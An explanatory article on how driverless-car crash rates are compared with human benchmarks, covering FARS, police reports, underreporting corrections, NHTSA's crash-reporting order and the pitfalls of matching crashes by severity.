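# Validating self-driving cars against human crash statistics

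## What it means to validate a self-driving car against human drivers

Validating a self-driving car against human drivers means comparing how often it crashes with how often people crash over a similar amount and kind of driving. Companies that run driverless taxis publish such comparisons as evidence that their cars make roads safer, and insurers and academic researchers use them to check the claim. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to find crash records and mileage that are measured the same way for people and machines. The Congressional Research Service told the US Congress in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) that developers, universities and research institutes had reached no consensus on how to assess these vehicles, which is partly why their benchmarks and findings vary.

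### Levels of automation

Most engineers and regulators describe driving automation with a six-level scale from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. A Level 0 car can warn its driver or brake briefly in an emergency. Level 1 adds sustained help with either steering or speed, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Level 2 helps with both at once. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both sold to the public, are Level 2 systems. They count only as driver assistance because a human has to watch the road throughout and stays responsible for the driving.

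At Level 3 and above, the machine does all of the driving, at least under set conditions, and is usually called an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person must still sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. Level 3 cars first appeared in 2021 and remain very rare. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather for which its developer designed it. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, but none exists yet.

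Driverless cars now work mainly as taxis in particular cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and ran roughly 4,000 cars by October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). On its public safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Tesla has driven far fewer. It announced in September that its Robotaxi cars had passed one million miles with no safety monitor inside (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By November it offered rides without a monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas.

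Driverless miles, those with no human driver in the car, matter more for validation than test miles, because a person behind the wheel can step in before a crash happens. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reviewed company crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, and 25 of those happened while a human was supervising (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). A working group from Waymo, IIHS, insurers, universities and other developers has set out recommendations for such studies in *RAVE checklist*, where Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) warn against using supervised driving to make claims about how a system performs alone.

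### Crashes per mile

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles in which they could have happened, which researchers call the exposure. Dividing by exposure matters because the number of miles driven changes over time. US road deaths fell only 12% between 1976 and 2024, from 44,525 to 39,345. But Americans drove about two and a half times as far in 2024, some 3.3 trillion miles, so the rate fell by almost two-thirds, from 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles to 1.20. Similarly, a growing taxi fleet will probably have more crashes every year because it drives more, even if each mile becomes safer.

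The same information can appear upside down, as miles per crash. "One crash every million miles" has an appealing ring, and for a single fleet it does no harm. Comparisons are another matter, as an example from Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues makes clear. Take two automated systems, each with its own human benchmark (the human crash rate against which analysts judge it):

| | Miles per crash, system | Miles per crash, humans | Crashes per million miles, system | Crashes per million miles, humans | Reduction |
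|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 1 | 1.33 | 25% |
| System B | 500,000 | 250,000 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Over a million miles, System A avoids a third of a crash and System B avoids two, even though both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than people do. The expected number of crashes is the crash rate times the distance driven, so it falls in a straight line as the rate falls. It falls along a curve as miles per crash increase, because the distance driven is divided by that figure. An extra 250,000 miles between crashes therefore prevents many more crashes when crashes are frequent than when they are rare. Miles per gallon misleads car buyers in the same way. Rates per mile can also simply be added, so 5 crashes of one kind and 10 of another per million miles make 15, while the matching distances between crashes, 200,000 and 100,000 miles, combine into about 67,000.

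In the table, System B has the larger percentage reduction but still crashes twice as often as System A. This is possible because a percentage reduction depends as much on the human crash rate used for comparison as on the system's own crash rate.

### Before release and after

"Validation" covers two separate jobs. The first is deciding that a car is safe enough before it goes out without a driver, and the second is checking later whether it was.

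A new version of the software has no driverless record on public roads when it is released, so the developer must forecast one from simulation, closed courses and road testing. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe how their employer, Waymo, does this. The company reviews each release candidate against twelve criteria, one of which compares a predicted collision rate per million miles, broken down by severity, with a benchmark from human crash statistics. The prediction draws on collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operations, and on simulations of how such events might have gone differently. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they should not. Favarò and colleagues hold that no single method can cover all the risk, and they publish no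 numerical targets.

Developers commonly gather this material into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo described its version in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The argument usually has to show "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry standards that doesn't require zero crashes or explicitly require fewer crashes than human drivers have. The evidence can include pass-or-fail checks as well as crash rates. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rule on following distance, which engineers can check across many traffic scenarios. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), manufacturers need a convincing argument both before release and once the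 cars are on the road, and can expect it to be scrutinized again in liability cases.

After a self-driving car is released, crash statistics can directly show how its safety compares with that of human drivers, but only once enough crashes and miles have accumulated. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes this delay between a technology's first deployment and the point when there is enough mileage for statistical analysis. It gives the example of the airbag, which General Motors first deployed in the early 1970s. The federal estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives covers 1975 to 2017. Some early designs also put certain occupants at risk, and manufacturers changed them.

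On its data page, Waymo uses the safety case to support the claim that a car is "safe enough" and the crash comparison for validation after deployment. The company adds that each good result builds confidence in the release process, and therefore in the prospects for new areas. That is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. A crash record from Phoenix is direct evidence about the cars that drove there, but it is evidence about a new release in Denver only to the extent that the software, the streets and the company's judgement carry over.

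### Four numbers

Waymo says that comparing crash rates requires "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the automated fleet, and crashes and miles for human drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period. IIHS put Waymo's rate 68% below the human rate, which implies about 4 human crash involvements per million miles, or roughly 900,000 in total. Human crashes should be counted as involvements, with one for each driver in a crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the rate to compare with an automated car's.

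Each of these numbers depends on someone's decision about what to count, starting with what qualifies as a crash. For years, a federal reporting order required companies to log contacts as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Many human drivers, by contrast, don't report real collisions, and around half of all human crashes never reach the police. When IIHS applied a common-sense standard to 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, only 22% qualified as police-reportable.

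Human crash rates also vary by place. In the human benchmarks that Waymo uses, people have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet compared with a national average could look good or bad merely because of where it drives. Mileage is sometimes unavailable because federal rules do not require companies to report it. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which reports its mileage voluntarily.

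Which human drivers to use as the benchmark depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Waymo's main benchmark includes everyone who drives passenger vehicles on comparable roads in the area, including drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, because the company wants to measure its effect on current road safety. Someone who thinks a machine ought to match a sober, attentive driver would want a stricter benchmark, but it would be hard to build because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

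The last step is to work out how certain the result is, because crashes are rare and partly random. At the human rate of about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a fleet that had driven one million miles would have four on average. Chance could easily produce two or six instead, so neither count would show that the fleet was better or worse than people.

Whether a system is "safer than human drivers" is too broad a question for any one study to answer, so Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues advise researchers to narrow it before they calculate anything. Researchers can use four numbers to settle, or at least address, the narrower question of whether the system has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

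### The inference and its premises

The usual argument runs as follows. An automated fleet had fewer recorded crashes per mile than the human benchmark, so it is safer than the people it would replace, and it will stay that way. Waymo's figures through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, are the best-known starting point. Dividing by miles already removes the main weakness of raw crash counts, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the validity of the comparison still depends on how researchers build the benchmark, and on geography and operating domain. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

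1. **The records are complete enough.** Neither side has to include every crash, but analysts must know roughly how much is missing. If people hide more crashes than companies do, the human rate comes out too low and the machine looks worse than it is. A company that left out crashes would push the error the other way.
2. **The miles are alike.** The two sides drove on similar roads in similar conditions, or analysts have adjusted for the differences. Otherwise the gap in crash rates may reflect easy streets or good weather.
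3. **The sample is large enough.** The gap is wider than luck would plausibly produce, for the particular kind of crash in question.
4. **The future resembles the past.** The next software version, the next city and a much larger fleet will perform about as well as the cars that produced the record.

Complete records, comparable miles and a large sample are enough to conclude that, in the places and years studied, a fleet had fewer crashes of a certain kind per mile than the people driving there. The conclusion does not apply to other companies' cars, and it does not necessarily apply to more severe crashes. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues caution that a given percentage drop in minor crashes does not imply the same drop in severe ones, because the two have partly different causes.

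Any claim about next year's driving also needs the fourth premise, but the cars and their software keep changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions because separating them would leave too few for a statistical test, so its overall crash rate doesn't describe any single version. Stumpf writes that the company reportedly plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, far more than the current record covers.

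## Where the human crash figures come from and what they miss

Police officers, insurers and researchers each record some crashes on American roads and miss others. The more crashes a source misses, the more a human benchmark based on it understates the crash rate. Police and insurance records also don't include how many miles people drove, so analysts have to take mileage from separate traffic estimates.

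### Deaths

Fatal crashes have the best records. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has data on them going back to 1975 in its Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). FARS is a census, which means it tries to include every fatal crash. A crash qualifies if it involved a motor vehicle travelling on a public road and killed someone, inside or outside a vehicle, within 30 days. The 30-day limit excludes very few people. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) added only 145 later deaths to the 36,355 in FARS for 2019.

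The latest US rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, based on an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for all of 2025, based on 36,640 deaths and about 3.32 trillion vehicle miles. The half-year figure may understate the full-year rate because the rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

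Early figures for both deaths and miles driven are provisional. NHTSA projects recent deaths from faster, less complete counts and revises them as police reports come in. It first estimated 17,140 deaths for the first half of 2025, a rate of 1.06 per 100 million miles, and now gives 17,175 deaths and a rate of 1.05. The rate fell although deaths rose because the mileage estimate also went up. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit with its own counting rules, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12, about 10% above the government's (*Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*).

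Because FARS is a census, analysts can break it down by place. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, with California at 1.11 and Arizona at 1.50. *High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* combines FARS records for 2023 with federal mileage figures and GPS data to produce rates for 50 urban areas. These rates are better suited than the national rate to comparison with a fleet because they count passenger vehicles involved in fatal crashes instead of people killed.

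FARS records only fatal crashes, so it can't support any conclusion about crashes that everyone survives, which are nearly all crashes. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that the United States had 14.2 million crashes in 2019, of which about one in 420 was fatal.

### Police reports

For crashes without a death, most human benchmarks rely on police reports. Somebody has to call the police, an officer has to decide that the crash merits a report, and a state agency then adds the report to a central file. When nobody is hurt, the officer's decision often depends on the cost of the damage. Blincoe and colleagues list reporting thresholds of $300 in Arizona, $500 in Georgia, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. In Pennsylvania the test is whether a vehicle needed towing. The same $700 dent can therefore end up in the state file in Phoenix but not in Los Angeles.

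State files are meant to hold every police report, so an analyst can use them to calculate the crash rate for one city or county. Waymo's benchmarks come from these files. They are harder to use across state lines because states define injuries differently and their official counts can differ from federal ones. Blincoe and colleagues found that the data NHTSA collects electronically from 18 states often differed from those states' official counts.

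NHTSA estimates national crash figures using the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), which replaced an older sample in 2016. The agency samples police reports from around the country, weights each one by how many similar crashes it represents, and adds up the weights to get a national estimate. Estimates from the older sample were 10 to 15% below the states' own totals. Blincoe and colleagues found that the CRSS estimate differed from state totals by less than half a percent, although it ranged from 3% above to 7% below them when they chose differently among conflicting state figures.

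The CRSS is useful for national crash rates and for the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses CRSS data up to 2024 for the mix of crash types. Waymo cites national totals for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. But the CRSS is a national sample, with too few crashes from any one city to give a reliable local rate.

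Police in almost every state grade injuries on a five-letter scale called KABCO. K means killed, A a disabling injury, B an evident injury that isn't disabling, C a possible injury, and O no apparent injury. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category covers crashes in which at least one person was graded A or K.

The officers who choose these letters have no medical training, and an ambulance may have taken the victim away before they arrive. Blincoe and colleagues compared police grades with medical assessments of the same people. Among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 26% of those whom police graded as uninjured were injured. Of those graded A, 63% had only minor or moderate injuries on the medical scale. These comparisons use data from the 1980s, and the researchers' work with newer data covers people inside vehicles. At least some of the error should cancel out in Waymo's serious-injury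 results, because the company also takes the grades for its own cars' serious crashes from police reports.

### Miles driven

State highway departments estimate how many miles people drive by counting the vehicles that pass points on the road, using some permanent sensors and others that stay in place for a few days. From these counts they estimate the average daily traffic on a stretch of road, then multiply it by the length of the stretch. If 10,000 vehicles a day use two miles of road, they drive 20,000 vehicle miles a day, or 7.3 million a year. Many small roads have no recent count, so states estimate their traffic from samples of similar roads. The Federal Highway Administration compiles the states' annual figures. It also uses data from the permanent sensors to estimate monthly changes in traffic, which it publishes in a series called Traffic Volume Trends. NHTSA uses the miles from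 that series in its early estimates of the death rate.

Any error in the estimate of miles driven also makes the crash rate wrong. If an agency overestimates the miles driven in a city by 5%, the human crash rate there will be about 5% too low, and an automated fleet will look slightly worse by comparison than it should.

The larger limitation is that mileage data lack many details that crash reports often contain. A traffic sensor registers a passing car but not whether its driver was drunk, 17 years old or working for Uber. Many features of the road are missing too. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), points out that national crash data describe the type of location in detail while national mileage data do not. Waymo also can't adjust for the hour, even though crash rates are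 generally higher late at night, because its mileage source gives only annual averages.

### Insurance claims and unreported crashes

Insurance claims capture some of the crashes that police reports miss. Insurers record a claim when somebody asks for money, whether or not the police came. In a federal survey, 64% of vehicles damaged in crashes without injuries had been reported to the police and 79% to an insurer, while 15% had been reported to neither.

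Insurance claims can also miss crashes, because drivers may pay for small repairs themselves, and the records belong to private companies. The type of claim also determines which crashes are included. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers using third-party liability claims, which come from people who hold the insured driver responsible for their losses. A driver who is hit while waiting at a red light would not normally face such a claim.

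In late 2009 and the first half of 2010, a contractor for NHTSA interviewed about 2,300 households in which the respondent had been in a crash during the previous 12 months. The survey was part of an effort to find out how many crashes never reach police records. Blincoe and colleagues used the results differently for property damage and for injuries.

For crashes with property damage only, the survey alone suggested that people had not told the police about 35.8% of damaged vehicles. But insurers' records contained many more claims from uninjured owners than the survey or the police data implied. Blincoe and colleagues trusted the insurers' records more and estimated that 59.7% of damaged vehicles were missing from police records. That includes vehicles in crashes that people reported but the police did not file because the damage was below the state's threshold.

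For injuries, Blincoe and colleagues began with estimates from an earlier edition of their study, which combined the survey with police, health-survey and hospital data. That edition left out injured people other than the survey respondent. Some responses showed whether anyone else in the car was hurt, and including those people raised the total number of injured by a factor of 1.51. After this adjustment, they estimate that 31.9% of injury crashes go unreported. The unreported share is 33.9% for people with minor injuries, 27.2% for moderate injuries and 6.3% for the next level of severity. They assume that the police learn of all injuries more severe than that.

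Waymo gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% in its description of methods and 69.7% in its FAQ, and credits both to Blincoe and colleagues. The original figure is 59.7%, so 69.7% is probably a typo. In a comparison of minor crashes, the error would raise the corrected human rate by a third. It doesn't affect Waymo's injury results, which use the underreporting figure for injuries.

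### Working the correction

Suppose that people have 100 injury crashes and the police record 68 of them. To get from 68 back to 100, an analyst divides by 0.68. Adding 32% to 68 would give only about 90, because the 32% is a share of all injury crashes and not of the recorded ones. In general, if a share *u* of crashes goes unreported:

true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − *u*)

With *u* at 0.32, the correction raises the human crash rate by 47%. Waymo's published benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles already includes it. Multiplying by 0.68 takes it out again and gives about 2.56, the rate that police actually recorded. The following table does the same for three cities:

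| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, corrected | Human benchmark, uncorrected | Reduction, corrected | Reduction, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 2.56 | 82% | 74% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 90% | 85% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 65% | 49% |

Even without the correction for unreported crashes, people have almost four times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo overall. If half of human injury crashes went unreported instead of a third, the human benchmark would rise to about 5.1 and Waymo's reduction to 87%. The correction matters more where the gap is narrower. In Los Angeles, Waymo's injury crash rate is about half the human rate without the correction and about a third with it.

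Leaving out the correction would bias the comparison against self-driving cars, because some human injury crashes go unreported while companies must report every alleged injury. Crashes in which an airbag deploys offer a partial check. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for these crashes, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported, and the reduction is again 82%.

### One correction for every city

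The 32% is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges evidence that underreporting differs from place to place. Reporting thresholds, police practice and the mix of crashes all vary. A city where most collisions happen at low speed will have more minor injuries, which people most often fail to report.

Blincoe and colleagues found far more injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 2018 hospital records than in the CRSS estimates, which are based on police reports. The national correction may therefore be too small for these groups, and for cities where many people walk or cycle.

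Local police practice may distort the comparison in San Francisco. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The article suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as police-reportable might be the reason. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, however, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities. Both results would make sense if San Francisco's police recorded most injuries but few minor collisions, since the human rate for all crashes would then be much too low. Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are better at avoiding injuries there than at avoiding minor collisions.

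The interviews behind the correction are also more than 16 years old. NHTSA commissioned the survey because it worried that mobile phones, car prices and changes in police practice had made the previous estimates obsolete. Waymo says it isn't straightforward to calculate a margin of error for the 32%, because the estimate combines several sources. The margins of error on Waymo's injury results account for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for the possibility that the true share in Phoenix is, say, 20% or 45%.

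### Measuring drivers directly

Researchers can avoid police records by putting sensors and cameras in people's cars to record both the miles driven and the crashes, including small bumps that no one would report. The best-known American study of this kind, SHRP2, recorded about 35 million miles of driving in six places over two years, according to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. That is enough to study minor crashes but yields few serious ones.

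Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan led a study that applied this method to a benchmark for driverless taxis. Her team worked with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, General Motors and Cruise, then GM's driverless-taxi company. From 2016 to 2018 they followed ride-hail drivers on the San Francisco streets where Cruise first planned to operate, which excluded certain faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 miles per hour.

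The Michigan researchers had a large fleet with simpler equipment, and Virginia Tech had a smaller one with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both fleets, so the researchers could see which crashes one system had detected and the other had missed. They used this overlap in a statistical model to estimate the crashes that either system had missed. Over 5.6 million miles, they estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,400 miles.

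That is about 20 times the national rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles. Underreporting explains only part of the difference, because the national figure includes motorways and quiet rural roads, and the San Francisco figure includes contacts too slight for any police report. Cruise also calculated a rate for crashes with a "meaningful risk of injury", which mostly meant those above a certain change in speed, and found 66, or 11.8 per million miles. The two systems agreed about these crashes, so Cruise was confident that the study had missed none. The figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's San Francisco benchmark of 6.71, which counts crashes with a reported injury, because many of Cruise's 66 may have hurt nobody.

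The study fits its purpose better than national police data would because it measured people doing the same job as a driverless taxi, on similar streets in the same city. But Cruise stood to gain from a high human crash rate, and its staff developed the model that combined the two fleets. The company then used the result to judge its cars. It also halved the overall rate to 32.5 to represent crashes that the human driver mainly caused, assuming that one driver is usually to blame when two cars collide.

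Ride-hail companies hold much larger records of miles and crashes, and California's utilities commission requires them to file annual reports. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) tried to use these reports for San Francisco. Uber's report for 2020 was almost complete, but Lyft had supplied only 30% of the required data. The following year both companies redacted most of their trip records as confidential, so the comparison could cover only Uber's drivers in 2020.

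## Counting the crashes of automated cars

Police records leave out many minor collisions between human drivers, but American records for automated cars include scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police, because companies must report them. Companies send these reports to NHTSA under its Standing General Order (SGO), the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The latest amendment took effect on June 16, 2025.

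### Who has to report, and when

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA lists by name. In March 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and taxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car doesn't have to touch anything. When a robotaxi brakes hard and two cars behind it collide, the crash also counts as the robotaxi's if its braking contributed or someone alleges that it did.

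The crash must have happened on a public road, and the automated or driver-assistance system must have been on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. At 30 miles per hour a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the file includes crashes in which a human had taken over well before the impact. NHTSA wants the wide window because handing over control takes time and drivers can be confused about whether they or the car is driving.

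A company's deadline runs from the day it hears of the crash, even if the only source is a news story or a lawsuit and nobody has checked the facts. The deadlines depend on how serious the crash was and which kind of system was on. In this table, each row assumes that none of the rows above it applies:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
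| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the company's car | No report | No report |

Companies that file late, incomplete or false reports can be fined as much as $27,874 a day for each violation, although the total for a related series of violations is capped at about $139 million.

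### What changed in 2025

Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a death, a trip to hospital or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. They complained that this meant keeping staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA often took several days to follow up anyway, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), so it extended the deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and dropped the monthly report for companies that had nothing to report.

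The $1,000 threshold is the change that matters most for statistics. Previously, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system. The threshold removes fewer crashes than its name suggests, since a scrape that causes less than $1,000 of damage is exempt only if another vehicle hit the automated car. NHTSA mainly wanted to stop receiving reports about stationary robotaxis that other vehicles had bumped. Companies must still report some of those crashes, because a small knock to a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than $1,000 to repair.

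As a result, counts of minor crashes before and after June 2025 aren't comparable. The amendment also lets companies leave some minor injuries out of their reports. Waymo states in its FAQ that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but that was true only under the old rule. If another car gently bumps a waiting robotaxi and the passenger complains of a sore neck, the company no longer has to report the crash, provided that nobody goes to hospital and the damage is slight. Such cases are probably few, and a company may report them anyway, but leaving them out would make its injury rate slightly too low.

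### The 2026 renewal

Federal agencies need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from companies. NHTSA last obtained approval for the order in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026 the agency announced it would seek an extension. By late May it was asking for a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests the approval had lapsed. Companies kept reporting, and NHTSA's public data run to May 15.

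NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) responds to 14 comments on renewing its crash-reporting order. The agency kept the order unchanged and asked OMB to extend its approval for three years. It expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance. The order, issued in April 2025, runs for three years, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

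### Why the raw file misleads

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and uses the reports to find possible defects, so even a scraped bumper may be worth knowing about. But dividing the number of rows in the file by a fleet's mileage gives a rate that isn't comparable with rates from police data.

One crash can appear in several rows of NHTSA's crash data, because companies file updates and more than one company may report it. NHTSA adds an incident number so users can match reports, but warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the number may be missing or wrong when a company omits or mistypes details such as the vehicle's identification number.

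Even without duplicates, most of the records aren't comparable with human crashes in police files. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA in April that, for its own study of crash rates, it had dropped 25% of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. That left the 736 crashes, of which it judged only 22% police-reportable. It must therefore have started with about 980 unique records, of which only one in six was comparable.

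Many of the discarded crashes were very slight. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. The company also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle and crashes in which it was legally parked, because police data would not attribute either kind to its cars. Police files treat a parked car as a fixed object.

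Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written narrative of the crash. The narrative is often the only way to tell a scrape from a serious collision. Redaction also affects reports of severe crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on three fatal crashes in which Tesla had listed its driver-assistance system as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records.

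Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites federal counts from July 2021 to November 2023 of more than 2,400 crashes with driver assistance and nearly 340 with automated driving systems. These totals don't show which technology is safer. Driver assistance is in millions of private cars, and its makers report only the more serious crashes, some of which they may never hear about. A robotaxi company has sensors and a live connection to its fleet, while a carmaker with little remote data may depend on an owner to call. A company with better data can look worse just because it knows about more of its crashes.

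### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Even with a clean list of crashes, it is easy to choose the wrong human rate. Government summaries usually give the number of crashes, but a fleet's record gives the number of times its own vehicles crashed. The national police totals for 2022 give two rates:

5,930,496 crashes ÷ 3.2 million million miles = 1.9 crashes per million miles

10,528,849 vehicles ÷ 3.2 million million miles = 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles

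An analyst should compare the fleet's crash rate with 3.3. The national mileage includes the miles driven by both cars in a collision, so the crash figure has to count both cars.

A fleet that drives 10 million miles as safely as the average person will have about 33 crashes. An analyst who uses the crash rate of 1.9 per million miles will expect 19 and conclude that the fleet crashes about three-quarters more often than people do. A fleet would have to crash more than 40% less often than the average driver to look equally safe.

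The lower kind of figure is easy to find in the literature. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, based on 6.7 million crashes a year. This is a valid count of crashes, but an analyst would have to multiply it by the average number of vehicles per crash, about 1.8, before comparing it with a fleet's rate. The result is roughly 3.7 crashed vehicles per million miles.

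Counting injured people causes a different problem. As a fleet grows, its cars will hit each other more, and its rate of injured people will tend to fall even if its cars crash just as often. Suppose two cars that have each driven a million miles collide, injuring two people. If one car belongs to the fleet, the fleet has two injured people per million miles. If both do, it has two in two million miles, or one per million. The rate of crashed vehicles is one per million miles in both cases. The federal file can't be used to count injured people anyway, because it gives only the worst injury in each crash.

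### Matching severity

Researchers have two main ways to find crashes in the federal file that resemble those in police files. They can keep only crashes with an outcome that both sources record, as Waymo does, or read the narratives and judge which crashes a person would have reported, as IIHS did.

Waymo counts crashes that involve an injury, an airbag deployment or a serious injury. For injuries, it counts every crash for which its federal report lists an alleged injury, and compares these crashes with police-reported injury crashes, corrected for underreporting. Airbag deployments need less interpretation because both sources record whether an airbag deployed. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on the injury grades in police reports.

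Outsiders can easily repeat this method using the report numbers that Waymo publishes, but it discards most crashes. Waymo's published rates imply about 180 injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles, of which only about three involved a serious injury. A fleet could also have fewer injury crashes than human drivers but more minor ones, and these results would not show it. Waymo publishes separate comparisons for minor crashes, which it considers less relevant to safety.

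The outcomes don't match perfectly either. Someone who first complains of pain days after a crash can enter the federal file through a claim to the company without entering a police file, which would make the fleet look worse. The serious-injury count could make the fleet look better than it is. Waymo requests a police report only when its own federal report lists the injury as serious or fatal, and IIHS says it is unclear whether companies grade injuries by the police scale. If Waymo called an injury moderate and an officer graded it A, for disabling, the count would leave it out. There are so few serious crashes that leaving out three would halve the count, although correcting the error would lower the reduction only from 95% to about 90%.

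IIHS read the crash narratives, which let it include collisions that caused real damage but no injuries. This gives a broader picture of how the cars drive. Besides Waymo's crashes, IIHS kept 50 involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026).

Classifying crashes from their narratives makes the result depend on the reader's judgement. If a stricter reader had classed 30% of the crashes as police-reportable instead of 22%, and the share for driverless Waymo crashes had risen in proportion, Waymo's rate would have been about 56% below the human rate instead of 68%. People also don't report every crash that a reasonable person would, so even a perfect reading of the narratives would not exactly match police records.

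Vague or redacted narratives make the task harder. IIHS found that "minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and at other times something like a broken rear windshield. More taxis also mean more incidents to code, and *Rise of the machines*, the paper in which IIHS published the study, calls coding narratives unsustainable as the number of incidents increases.

Jang addresses both difficulties, at least partly, by using a language model to sort the narratives into federal crash types, which saves labour, and two definitions of "police-reportable" to bracket the uncertain cases. A finding that holds under both definitions probably doesn't depend on how a reader classifies those cases. However, a language model can't recover a narrative that a company has redacted.

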